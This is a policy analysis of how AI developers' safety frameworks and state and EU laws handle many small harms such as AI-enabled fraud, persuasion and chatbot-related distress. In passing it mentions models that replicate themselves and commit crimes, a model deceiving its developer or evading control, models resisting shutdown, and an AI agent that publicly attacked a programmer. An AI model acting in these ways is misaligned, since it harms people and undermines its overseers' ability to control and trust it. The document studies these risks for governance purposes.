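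Outsiders can partly check how Meta applies the rule, because Meta promises to publish an evaluation report for each frontier model release, open or closed. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* has sections on chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. The framework puts fraud under cybersecurity, so readers could look in that section for fraud tests and compare them across models.

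### Volume in the rules on cyberattacks

Both of OpenAI's frameworks refer to the number of attacks as well as their severity. In the *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. OpenAI explains that such a model might upset the balance between attackers and defenders by increasing "the volume of existing cyberattacks". The second of the three cyber tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes models that can automate and multiply existing kinds of attack.

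The second tier can cover harms that are small one by one. A model could reach it without inventing a new kind of attack, if it let a small gang automate break-ins at reasonably well-protected companies and carry out many more of them.

The first and lowest tier includes models that give material technical help with attacks by known methods. One of OpenAI's examples is "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations". The criminal who used Claude in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organizations did something like this. A model that gave such help could fall in the first or second tier, depending mainly on how much of the work it automated and how well the victims had protected their networks.

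These tiers classify models by what they can do, but the number of attacks also depends on who can use a model, how well its safeguards work and how quickly victims repair their systems. Suppose one developer offers a second-tier model to 1,000 vetted security companies, and another lets anyone download an equally capable model. Both models are in the same tier, but the second could lead to far more intrusions.

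OpenAI allows for some of these differences when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It says it considers the scale and probability of harm, the strength of its safeguards, and evidence from monitoring after release. But neither framework sets a limit on the number of extra attacks or on extra annual losses in dollars. OpenAI therefore assesses whether a capability could increase total harm, but does not commit to estimating how large that total is.

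Safeguards against major attacks can still prevent minor ones. If a model refuses to find and exploit flaws in a power company's software, it will probably refuse to do the same with a dentist's software. These safeguards help much less with fraud, because the requests often look innocent.

OpenAI does add small harms together in one case. The *Preparedness Framework* lists "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a research category, which OpenAI studies but doesn't yet track as closely as its main categories. This category covers a model that can survive, copy itself, gather resources and commit crimes that "collectively" cause severe harm. So OpenAI would count thousands of thefts together if a self-sustaining AI system committed them, but it has no similar rule for thefts that thousands of people commit with its model's help.

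Victims lose the same amount whether one AI system commits the crimes or thousands of criminals do, but the two cases differ in who is responsible. Shutting down the AI system could stop all its crimes, while the criminals act independently. But if the criminals depend on one model, its developer can also affect all of them at once by improving its safeguards.

Google DeepMind comes close to considering how often harm occurs. When a model reaches one of the company's levels for misuse, the company decides whether the safeguards are sufficient based partly on the "historical incidence and severity of related events", so a record of frequent small attacks could influence the decision. But this is one of several considerations and has no stated limit, and a model that reaches none of the levels counts as acceptable without this step.

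The way developers identify threats also favours single large events. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), developers typically begin with the most severe possible outcomes. One method is to study past catastrophes such as NotPetya, malicious software that spread through companies around the world in 2017. The guidance also mentions economic damage from data breaches, but a team that starts from famous disasters can easily miss a type of harm that has never caused one.

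### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

Persuasion was a category in the first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI removed it in the second version, of April 2025, on the grounds that risks from persuasion didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of them need solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways. It bans the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigates covert attempts to influence public opinion. It also supports state laws and an industry standard for recording where content came from, so people can tell whether AI made it.

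Google did the opposite five months later. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that it added a category for "harmful manipulation", which covers models that criminals or others could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations. Google told Axios that it had developed new tests for this, including some with human participants.

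OpenAI later brought manipulation back into its rules with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. But OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets no tiers for manipulation, though it does for the other three categories. It argues that measures such as monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

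OpenAI's reasoning about severity fits the evidence on elections. Kapoor and Narayanan found little sign in 2024 that AI had made election deception much worse, and in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect on opinions was gone within ten months. A shift in opinion also doesn't by itself kill anyone or destroy property. But this argument relies on a definition of severe harm without defending it. If that definition covers only harms measured in deaths or dollars, no amount of damage to public debate will meet it.

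The call for society-wide solutions is partly fair. One company can't restore public trust in the news, and a common standard for labeling images would be more useful than a separate one for each developer. But labels do much less in a private conversation. A record of an image's origin would hardly have protected the people AI persuaded by text in Hackenburg's trials.

OpenAI's strongest point is that developers need to monitor how people use a persuasive model after release, because the damage depends on how many people use it and for what, which nobody can measure beforehand. Testing before release can still show whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last. A developer needs both kinds of evidence to estimate the total harm, which depends on how persuasive each conversation is and how many conversations there are.

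The change also affected fraud, which relies mainly on persuasion, although OpenAI discusses persuasion mostly in terms of politics. OpenAI's three tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model could become much better at persuading people to hand over their savings without reaching a higher level in any of them. One research category, on models that act for long periods without human direction, mentions tricking people as part of a larger attack, but it would not cover a scam in which a human directs the conversation.

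### What covers the lesser harms

All four developers say they deal with less severe harms elsewhere. OpenAI refers to its wider safety measures, Google DeepMind to its responsibility practices, and Meta to its safety and integrity processes. Anthropic names its usage policy, which sets out what customers may not do with its models, and its research on societal impacts.

These measures prevent harm. Anthropic shut down the dating-app operation and banned the extortionist's accounts, although neither case was close to catastrophic. A usage policy can also forbid fraud of any size, which a framework with a high threshold doesn't do.

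For harms in total, we would want to know whether a developer sets a limit, publishes the total, and would delay a release over a bad result. None of the five frameworks sets a limit on the total of these lesser harms. Developers have published some useful rates. OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress each week, and Sharma and colleagues measured how often Claude conversations had severe potential to give users false beliefs. Neither figure is a yearly total of harm.

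Developers could delay a release because of a lesser harm. Google DeepMind says other considerations may lead it to apply stricter safeguards than its framework requires, and Meta says its final decisions may take other factors into account, but neither statement requires a delay.

Suppose a new version of a chatbot raised the rate that Sharma and colleagues measured from 0.076 to 0.1 percent. At 100 million conversations a day, that would add 24,000 such conversations daily. Anthropic's framework would not require a response, because its four thresholds all concern other risks. The company's staff might well respond anyway, but outsiders would have no published limit to hold them to.

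### Harm that several developers share

Even a developer that set a limit would have to decide how to account for competitors' models. In the earlier example with two interchangeable models, AI added $1.8 billion to yearly fraud losses, but each developer could say that withdrawing its own model would prevent only $200 million. The frameworks differ in how far they allow this argument.

Google DeepMind accepts this argument most readily. It says the extra risk from releasing its own model is probably low if similar models with few safeguards are already public. That may be true of each release, but if every developer reasons this way, nobody is responsible for the $1.8 billion.

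OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards when a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, it must find that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit a race to the bottom but don't fully prevent it, because a company can weaken its safeguards and still be more protective than its least protective competitor.

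Anthropic has thought most about the combined effect of many developers. It writes that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on all of them, and promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from what others have already released. If it argues that its models add little risk while the risk from the whole industry is high, it must also explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public. When this argument plays a major part in a decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the decision.

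These explanations appear in Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Anthropic (2026) says they quantify risk across all its deployed models. They would be well suited to assessing aggregate harm, because they cover a group of models over time instead of one model before release. Anthropic must also explain in each report how it chose which risks to assess.

These reports currently have to cover only catastrophic risks. Anthropic could add a section on fraud, with an estimate of yearly losses involving its models, an uncertainty range, and a level of losses at which it would tighten its safeguards. It already knows how many accounts it bans for fraud and roughly what they were doing, but it would need data from banks, payment companies and other developers to complete the estimate.

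Including fraud in a framework wouldn't guarantee that a developer would stop a release because of it. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite separates what the company will do itself from recommendations for the whole industry that it can't promise to follow alone. In April 2026, Meta changed its instruction for high-risk models from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations". Both companies can change their own rules again, so a legal limit on fraud losses would bind them more firmly.

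## What laws and official codes count

The three American state laws on frontier AI, in California, New York and Illinois, all define a catastrophe by the damage from one incident. None of them sets a limit on yearly fraud losses. The European Union defines risk more broadly, in a way that could include a year of small harms, but it sets no numerical limit on their total.

### California's definition, clause by clause

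SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report certain incidents to the state. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, gives the definition of "catastrophic risk", and a risk has to meet every condition in that definition to count.

We can test the conditions on the hypothetical year of phone fraud described earlier, in which gangs took $5,000 from each of a million people and $1.8 billion of the $5 billion total was due to AI.

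| Condition | Does the year of fraud meet it? |
|---|---|
| The risk is foreseeable and material | Yes |
| It comes from a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Partly, since criminals also use smaller models and voice-cloning tools |
| The model materially contributes to the harm | Probably |
| More than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or property losses exceed $1 billion | Yes, if someone adds up the losses |
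| The harm arises from a single incident | No, because each incident costs $5,000 |
| The model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or listed crime with no meaningful human oversight | Mostly no, because people run the gangs |

The fifth condition excludes the fraud, and the sixth would exclude most of it even if legislators deleted the fifth. The list of crimes includes fraud, as "theft by false pretense", but the sixth condition requires the model to commit it with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A gang that used AI only to write better messages would not meet this condition, however much it stole, though one that left an AI agent to choose victims, talk to them and collect the money might.

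The second condition matters too, because much fraud doesn't require the most advanced models. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. SB 53 still applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It also excludes risks from information already available elsewhere in much the same form, such as a script for a scam call.

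Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, and for some of these the threshold is far lower. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and the model injures one person, the developer has to report it. If the model instead stole $900 million without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

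From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish "anonymized and aggregated" information about these incidents every year. The information will cover only incidents that each qualified separately, so a million small frauds would still be missing. Each year, another state department must recommend updates to three of the law's definitions, but these concern which models and developers the law covers, not what counts as a catastrophic risk.

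### The wording California dropped

An earlier draft of SB 53 was broader, counting harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53*. A gang's whole campaign could be a scheme even if each victim lost only a few thousand dollars. Americans lost $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, so a group responsible for a seventh of those losses would have passed $1 billion in one year.

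The draft was also less strict about human involvement. It covered models that assisted in a cyberattack and models that committed theft with "limited" human intervention. It could have added up the losses caused by one group of criminals, but it still would not have combined the losses caused by unrelated groups using the same model.

By September the bill no longer contained the words "scheme, or course of conduct". The second analysis, the same committee's *SB 53* (2025), explains that legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited the law's strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They also narrowed several definitions and merged the one for "dangerous capabilities" into the one for "catastrophic risk". The committee's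 list of changes doesn't mention the removal of "scheme, or course of conduct". Legislators broadened the bill in one respect, by lowering the threshold for deaths and serious injuries from 100 people to 50.

Legislators considered diffuse harm. The September analysis mentions cloned voices in financial scams and warns that persuasive chatbots could undermine democratic institutions if people used them at scale. It counts deepfakes and privacy violations among the harms that have already happened, and describes widespread social harm from malicious use as less well established. SB 53 mainly addresses the less established harms.

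### New York and Illinois

As the legislature first passed it, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, could have covered harms that are large only in total. It defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages, that a large developer's model "caused or materially enabled", and it did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The act also went further than California's law by prohibiting a developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

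Two conditions would still have excluded most fraud. First, except in cases involving weapons of mass destruction, the model had to act without meaningful human intervention and in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Helping someone else commit a crime also counted, so it isn't clear how the rule would have applied to a chatbot that writes scam messages on request. Second, if a human criminal did the damage, the developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor, the crime was a foreseeable and probable result, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. These are sensible tests for AI-enabled fraud, and a regulator could apply them to total harm as well as to a single case.

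The first version had a serious gap, though, because it gave no period over which to count the $1 billion. A model that enabled $50 million of autonomous theft a year would have reached the threshold after 20 years, and one that enabled $500 million a year would have reached it after two. A rule on totals has to specify a period, or any steady harm will eventually exceed the limit.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She was describing the bill as a whole, but the missing time period is a good example of that lack of specificity.

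New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the law's definition with California's, which requires the harm to come from a single incident. It did not add a time period over which harms could be counted together. It also removed the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

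Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same definition of catastrophic risk as the other two laws.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
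|---|---|---|---|
| Harm must arise from a single incident | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| First yearly state report on incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Can that report recommend any change to the law? | No such provision | Yes | Yes |

The Illinois auditors will check whether a developer has done what the law requires. They don't have to estimate how much harm the developer's models did that year, so an audit could find full compliance even if fraud involving those models had doubled.

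New York gives its regulator the most room to collect totals. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency, as long as they fit the law's purpose. It could ask each developer how many accounts it had banned for fraud and how many people those accounts had contacted. The department also supervises banks, which hold the rest of the evidence. But developers could object that the law concerns catastrophic risk and that ordinary fraud falls outside its purpose, and the office has no obligation to ask for these figures.

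A developer could also choose to cover total harm in its own framework. All three laws require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and in California and New York the attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't. If a company's framework included a limit on fraud, the state might be able to enforce it. Meta's framework already treats large-scale scams as a catastrophic outcome. Meta could argue that the laws define a framework as a set of procedures for catastrophic risk, and that its rule on scams goes beyond that definition.

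The same figures may enter federal law. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a July bill, also defines catastrophic risk with thresholds of more than 50 people and more than $1 billion.

### The European Union's definition

The EU AI Act (2024) requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. It sets no threshold in deaths or money. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and can spread at scale through the products and services that other companies build on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the European market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

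The year of phone fraud has a much better chance of qualifying under this definition, which doesn't require a single event, and a million victims is certainly a large scale. The first condition is the hardest to meet. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do, and many frauds don't require such a powerful model. In the German university trial, even small, freely available models wrote effective phishing emails. A provider could argue that fraud of this kind isn't specific to its best model. That argument would be weaker for a scam that depends on weeks of convincing conversation with thousands of people at once, if only the best models could do that.

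Reach also helps determine which models the rules cover, a point on which the Assembly committee's September analysis quotes a California expert group. By default, the EU treats a model as posing systemic risk if its training used 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. EU regulators can also consider other measures, including whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. California's definition of a frontier model depends only on computing power.

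The EU's definition of a "serious incident" covers many events that are far too small for California's definition. Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, it includes one death, serious harm to one person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. But each event has to qualify separately, and a $5,000 fraud may not be serious harm to property.

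Article 3(61) of the EU AI Act comes closest to adding small harms together. It defines a "widespread infringement" as a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms their collective interests across several countries. Either the breach affects people in at least two member states other than the one where it began or where the company responsible is based, or the same company commits the same kind of breach in at least three member states at once. If a company used AI to overcharge a million customers by €2 each, no customer would suffer serious harm, but the practice as a whole could qualify.

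However, the definition measures scale by the number of countries affected, not by victims or euros lost. The second version requires the same company to have committed every breach, so it would not cover unrelated gangs that use the same model. The duty to report a widespread infringement within two days applies to providers of "high-risk" systems. The Act identifies these mostly by their use, in areas such as hiring and policing, and they usually don't include ordinary chatbots.

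### Reach and accumulation in the Code of Practice

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that providers can follow to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Its safety chapter names four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The third risk includes models that make it much easier to carry out attacks in greater numbers. The fourth covers distorting people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personal targeting, when aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. This description is closer to the evidence on persuasion than anything in the American laws, although it doesn't mention fraud.

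Companies that sign this chapter must also look for systemic risks beyond the four it specifies. The Code suggests places to look, including public mental health and economic security. A provider could reasonably examine the weekly rates of distress that OpenAI published as a matter of public mental health, and fraud losses as a matter of economic security.

The Code treats reach as a reason to consider a risk systemic, and tells signatories to take the number of users into account. It is less clear about small harms that add up. It refers to "compounding or cascading" risks, but these are risks that set off other risks, as when a cyberattack leads to a shortage of medicine. A million separate frauds can add up to a large harm without setting off other risks. I read the Code as allowing, but not clearly requiring, a signatory to treat a year of fraud as a systemic risk.

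Signatories also have to decide in advance how much of each systemic risk they will accept. They choose these levels themselves and mostly define them by what a model can do. A company could therefore accept a model because its hacking ability falls below a certain level, without estimating how many extra break-ins its release would lead to.

From August 2, 2026, the Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The larger fine gives providers more reason to take the duty seriously, but the definition is so broad that whether they assess diffuse harms depends a lot on whether the Commission asks about them.

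### Rules without a per-incident threshold

The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) already requires a yearly assessment of risks that build up across a large population. It applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. Each must assess the risks from its design and use, including illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, effects on elections and public debate, and harm to public health or mental well-being. An outside auditor checks each company's compliance every year.

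A social media company covered by the law can't leave scam advertisements out of its risk assessment just because each victim loses only a few hundred euros. It has to consider how severe and how likely the harm is overall, and the law's preamble suggests considering whether the harm could affect a large number of people. This suits aggregate harm much better than a single-incident rule does. It is still weaker than tolerance-based monitoring, because the law sets no rate or total at which a company must act. The law requires measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective, and leaves companies, auditors and the Commission to argue about what those terms mean.

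The law is harder to apply to chatbots because it has no category for them. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine, but the part that only holds a conversation may not. A service with enough users must also be designated before the yearly duties apply, and they begin four months after designation.

In the United States, the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also covers harm to individuals, groups, organizations, society and the environment. It advises organizations to document how likely and how large each effect is, using evidence such as past use and public incident reports. An AI developer could estimate a yearly fraud total this way. But the framework is voluntary, and NIST lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate.

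SB 53 creates a weak link to this guidance. A developer's framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, which could include NIST's. But the developer only has to explain its approach, and only for catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) grades the risk of an AI system by where people use it, how capable it is and how widely people use it. The same fault would therefore matter more in an assistant with 100 million users than in one with 10,000.

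However, scale of use is only a rough guide to total harm. A tool with a few thousand users, most of them scammers, might do far more damage than a popular translation app. The Chinese framework is also guidance rather than law, and it doesn't set a maximum for losses over a year.

### The case for a single-incident rule

Developers can tell more easily when they have to act if the trigger is a single incident. A company with 72 hours to file a report needs to know when that period begins, and a total of many small harms has no obvious starting point. Gallup's estimate of American scam losses ranged from $33 billion to $114 billion. It would be unfair to penalize a company for missing a deadline that depended on where in that range the true figure lay.

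This is a good argument against using an estimated total to trigger an urgent report, but not against requiring a yearly report, which would be due on a fixed date whatever the total. SB 53 already requires scheduled reports. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

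The single-incident rule can also be unclear, because none of the three state laws defines a single incident. If criminals release one piece of malicious software and it damages 50,000 companies, a court could count this as one incident or 50,000. A rule on total harm would avoid this question, but it would raise others about which period and population to count.

A stronger reason is that cause is harder to prove when the harm is spread across many small cases. After one large attack, investigators can look for the model's part in it, often in the developer's own records. For a year of fraud, they can only estimate the share AI caused, and developers of similar models can blame each other. A court should want better evidence than that before making a company pay for victims' losses.

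The state laws don't make developers pay for victims' losses. California penalizes developers for failing to publish a required document, making false statements, failing to report an incident, or breaking their own frameworks. None of these penalties requires proof that a model caused a particular loss. The difficulty of proving that would matter a great deal in a law on compensation, but much less in one that requires developers to publish what they know.

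Legislators also wanted to limit the burden on developers. A company can't estimate national fraud losses without data from banks and the police, and it would be wasteful for every developer to try. Requiring a report on every fraud would also be a mistake, since an office that received a million reports a year would probably read few of them. Counting the accounts a developer banned for fraud each year would take much less work. Anthropic has already published a similar count for cyberattacks, and the strictest duties in these laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A public agency could combine the counts with victims' records.

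Perhaps the most natural reason to leave fraud out of frontier AI laws is that other laws already prohibit it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both state that they leave duties under other laws in place. Police can arrest scammers, and regulators can sue companies that deceive their customers. If existing fraud laws worked well enough, covering fraud in a frontier AI law would add little.

Murder, extortion and theft are also crimes under other laws, but SB 53 still includes them when a model commits them on a large enough scale. It is meant to make developers look for dangers before anyone commits a crime. Laws against fraud mostly deal with known offenders, one case at a time, and many offenders are abroad. The FBI counts complaints that mention AI, but no developer has to respond when that count rises. Existing laws are a good reason not to create a second crime of fraud, but they don't require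 anyone to work out how much AI adds to total fraud.

California's committee also explained the law's scope by saying it wanted to follow the state's expert group and focus on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. This helps explain why the law lists crimes that a model commits by itself and help with weapons, but not why the harm must come from one incident. In the hypothetical year of fraud, the $1.8 billion that AI adds is also a marginal risk, and it exceeds the law's dollar threshold.

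Of these reasons, I find the need for a clear trigger and the difficulty of proving cause the most convincing. They support continuing to base urgent reports and liability on single incidents, but they don't justify having no yearly assessment.

### The instruments compared

The table shows whether each law or code allows small harms to count together, whether it requires anyone to assess them, and whether it limits the total.

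| Instrument | Can totals count? | Must anyone assess them? | Is there a limit on the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Not as catastrophic risk | No | No |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | Not as catastrophic risk, but the regulator may be able to request data | No | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Not as catastrophic risk | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, if the harm meets the definition of systemic risk | No |
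| EU Code of Practice | Yes, with reach as an explicit factor | Only if a signatory identifies the harm as a systemic risk | Signatories set their own levels, mostly for capabilities |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes | Yes, every year, for designated services | No |
| NIST framework | Yes | No, it is voluntary | No, each organization decides |
| China's framework 2.0 | Yes, through scale of use | No, it is guidance | No |

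## Testing incident rules on real cases, and how other fields add small events together

A rule with a high threshold could still cover many small harms if assessors had to group incidents with the same cause before judging their severity. Gomez and colleagues wrote rules that include this step and tested them on ten real cases. They began with 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and older rules in fields such as public health and finance, and reduced them to eight, which an assessor works through in order.

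| Criterion | Question for the assessor |
|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did AI help cause the harm, and how certain is that? |
| 2. Scope | Does existing law exclude this kind of case, such as military use? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal a model, or did its developer lose control of it? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the case share a root cause with earlier ones within a set period? |
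| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it on a scale from 1 to 5? |
| 6. Spread | Do countries have to work together to contain it? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Will permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided harm reveal a weakness that other systems share? |

Each case has three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means the case needs no international response. A case reaches "escalate" only if it meets criterion 3 or involves cross-border harm of at least level 4. A discarded case may still be serious for the country where it happened.

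| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Espionage by Chinese-linked hackers using Claude Code; sexualized images made with Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; Russian influence campaigns; false stories that a Russian network planted for AI models to learn from |
| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code |
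| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed use of AI; the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The test provides little evidence of how accurate the rules are, because the same researchers wrote the rules, chose the cases and judged them, and had no independent judgements to compare with their own. It is more useful for finding cases where the rules don't lead to a clear judgement.

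### Two cases that depend on grouping

Thousands of unconnected people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualized images of real people, including minors, without their consent. Gomez and colleagues cite a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. At that rate, users would have made a million images in about six days, but we can't work out the actual total from a peak rate.

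The case doesn't meet criterion 3, so it can reach "escalate" only if the harm is severe enough. A single image might rate 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity. Under criterion 4, the assessor can treat all the images as one case, because they come from the same feature of the same product, and rate their combined harm.

The assessor treats psychological harm from chatbots the same way, grouping conversations because a single one would not usually count as severe. The evidence includes OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress, and reports of hospitalizations and deaths. Criterion 1 is harder to apply here, because nobody can tell from one conversation whether the user would have come to harm without the chatbot.

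Gomez and colleagues say that grouping raised both cases to the level needed for escalation. But they also report that neither case reached level 4 in any category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to combine those scores. By the paper's own rules, both cases should have been alerts at most. The researchers seem to have escalated them because regulators had clearly treated the harm as severe.

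Besides grouping events, the assessor therefore needs a way to rate how much worse a harm becomes as the number of victims grows. Fraud losses add up in dollars, but humiliation and emotional dependence have no such unit, and Gomez and colleagues found that the severity scale's descriptions don't fit them. A scale could instead set a number of victims for each level, so a harm rated 3 for one person would be rated 4 if it happened to 10,000. Gomez and colleagues also suggest a higher rating when the victims are especially vulnerable, such as children or people with psychosis.

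The result also depends on how broadly the assessor defines a shared cause. Gomez and colleagues allow the cause to be a technical fault, a capability of the model, or the context in which people use it. A million phone frauds by unrelated gangs share a cause if the model's ability to write convincing scripts counts as one, but not if the gangs must have exploited the same technical fault. A gang that switches between models could belong to several groups or none.

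### Harm that never starts or stops

Even a good rule for grouping small events works badly when the harm is ongoing. An incident report usually has to include the date something went wrong. If a chatbot gives harmful replies to a small share of its users every day in every country, no such date exists, and the harm always crosses borders.

A regulator who treats an ongoing harm as an incident has to keep an alert in place permanently, and people soon ignore it, but a regulator who waits for a distinct event never issues an alert at all. To avoid both problems, Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, which triggers an alert when the harm's rate, severity or distribution changes unusually, rather than whenever the harm is present.

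Suppose a developer checks a random sample of conversations each week and estimates how many contain a reply that confirms a user's delusion. Over six months, the average is 800 per million conversations. The developer and a regulator agree that the normal range is 720 to 880 per million, and that the developer must act if the rate stays above 880 for three weeks in a row or if the estimated number of such conversations passes 100,000 in any week.

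| Situation | Rate per million | Conversations a week | Harmful conversations a week | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 800 | 100 million | 80,000 | No action |
| One bad week | 920 | 100 million | 92,000 | No action yet |
| Three bad weeks after an update | 920 | 100 million | 92,000 | Rate trigger |
| Same rate, half as many conversations again | 800 | 150 million | 120,000 | Total trigger |

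Once a trigger is met, the developer might have ten days to explain the change and either correct it or restore the previous version. The second trigger exists because a product can harm more people simply by becoming more popular.

The baseline has to stay fixed for some time to prevent the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warns about. A rate that rose by 2 percent every quarter would leave the normal range in the fifth quarter if the baseline were fixed, but would never leave it if the developer recalculated the baseline each quarter.

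Small developers would need a wider range. A chatbot with 100,000 conversations a week would have about 80 harmful ones on average, and the number would exceed the range by chance in about one week in six, even if the developer checked every conversation.

This approach's main weakness is that it treats the starting level as normal. In the example, 80,000 harmful conversations a week lead to no action. A tolerance can show that a harm is getting worse, but someone still has to decide whether the starting level is acceptable.

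Gomez and colleagues set out three steps for introducing such a system. Developers first have to agree on categories of harm, since OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure different things. They then have to measure continuously, instead of publishing occasional studies, before anyone can set sensible tolerances. Basel II, a set of international banking rules, similarly gave banks common categories for losses from fraud and failed systems, which made it possible to compare losses between banks.

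### What incident databases leave out

Most public databases of AI incidents rely on news reports, which favour dramatic events, so they may not provide good baselines. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) describe problems in maintaining a collection of more than 750 incidents. One difficult case is the scandal in which the Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It isn't clear when the harm began or ended, or whether it should count as one incident or as one for each family.

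Repeated failures are also hard to record. A chatbot with millions of users can mislead thousands of them even if it seldom makes mistakes, and no editor could write an entry for each case. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposes linking repeats to a known incident as "variants" if they involve the same causes and AI systems and similar harms. This saves editors work, but it doesn't count the repeats that nobody reported.

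Paeth and colleagues consider harm to society perhaps the hardest kind to analyze, because it may not be visible in any one person. Their example is a report that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud most often to people who already doubted the election. Paeth and colleagues recorded the case as an incident, although it is unclear whether any viewer was harmed.

A larger collection shows the same bias. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 1,331 reported incidents involving children. Sexualization was the main harm to the child in 316 of them, and addiction or compulsive use in 79. Jiao and colleagues warn against concluding that sexualization is the more common harm, because dependence on a chatbot builds up in private and rarely produces an event that anyone reports. They put no incidents in their category for erosion of trust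 in public information, but that isn't evidence that AI has left trust intact. Each incident could have only one code for wider social harm, so some may have damaged trust as a secondary effect.

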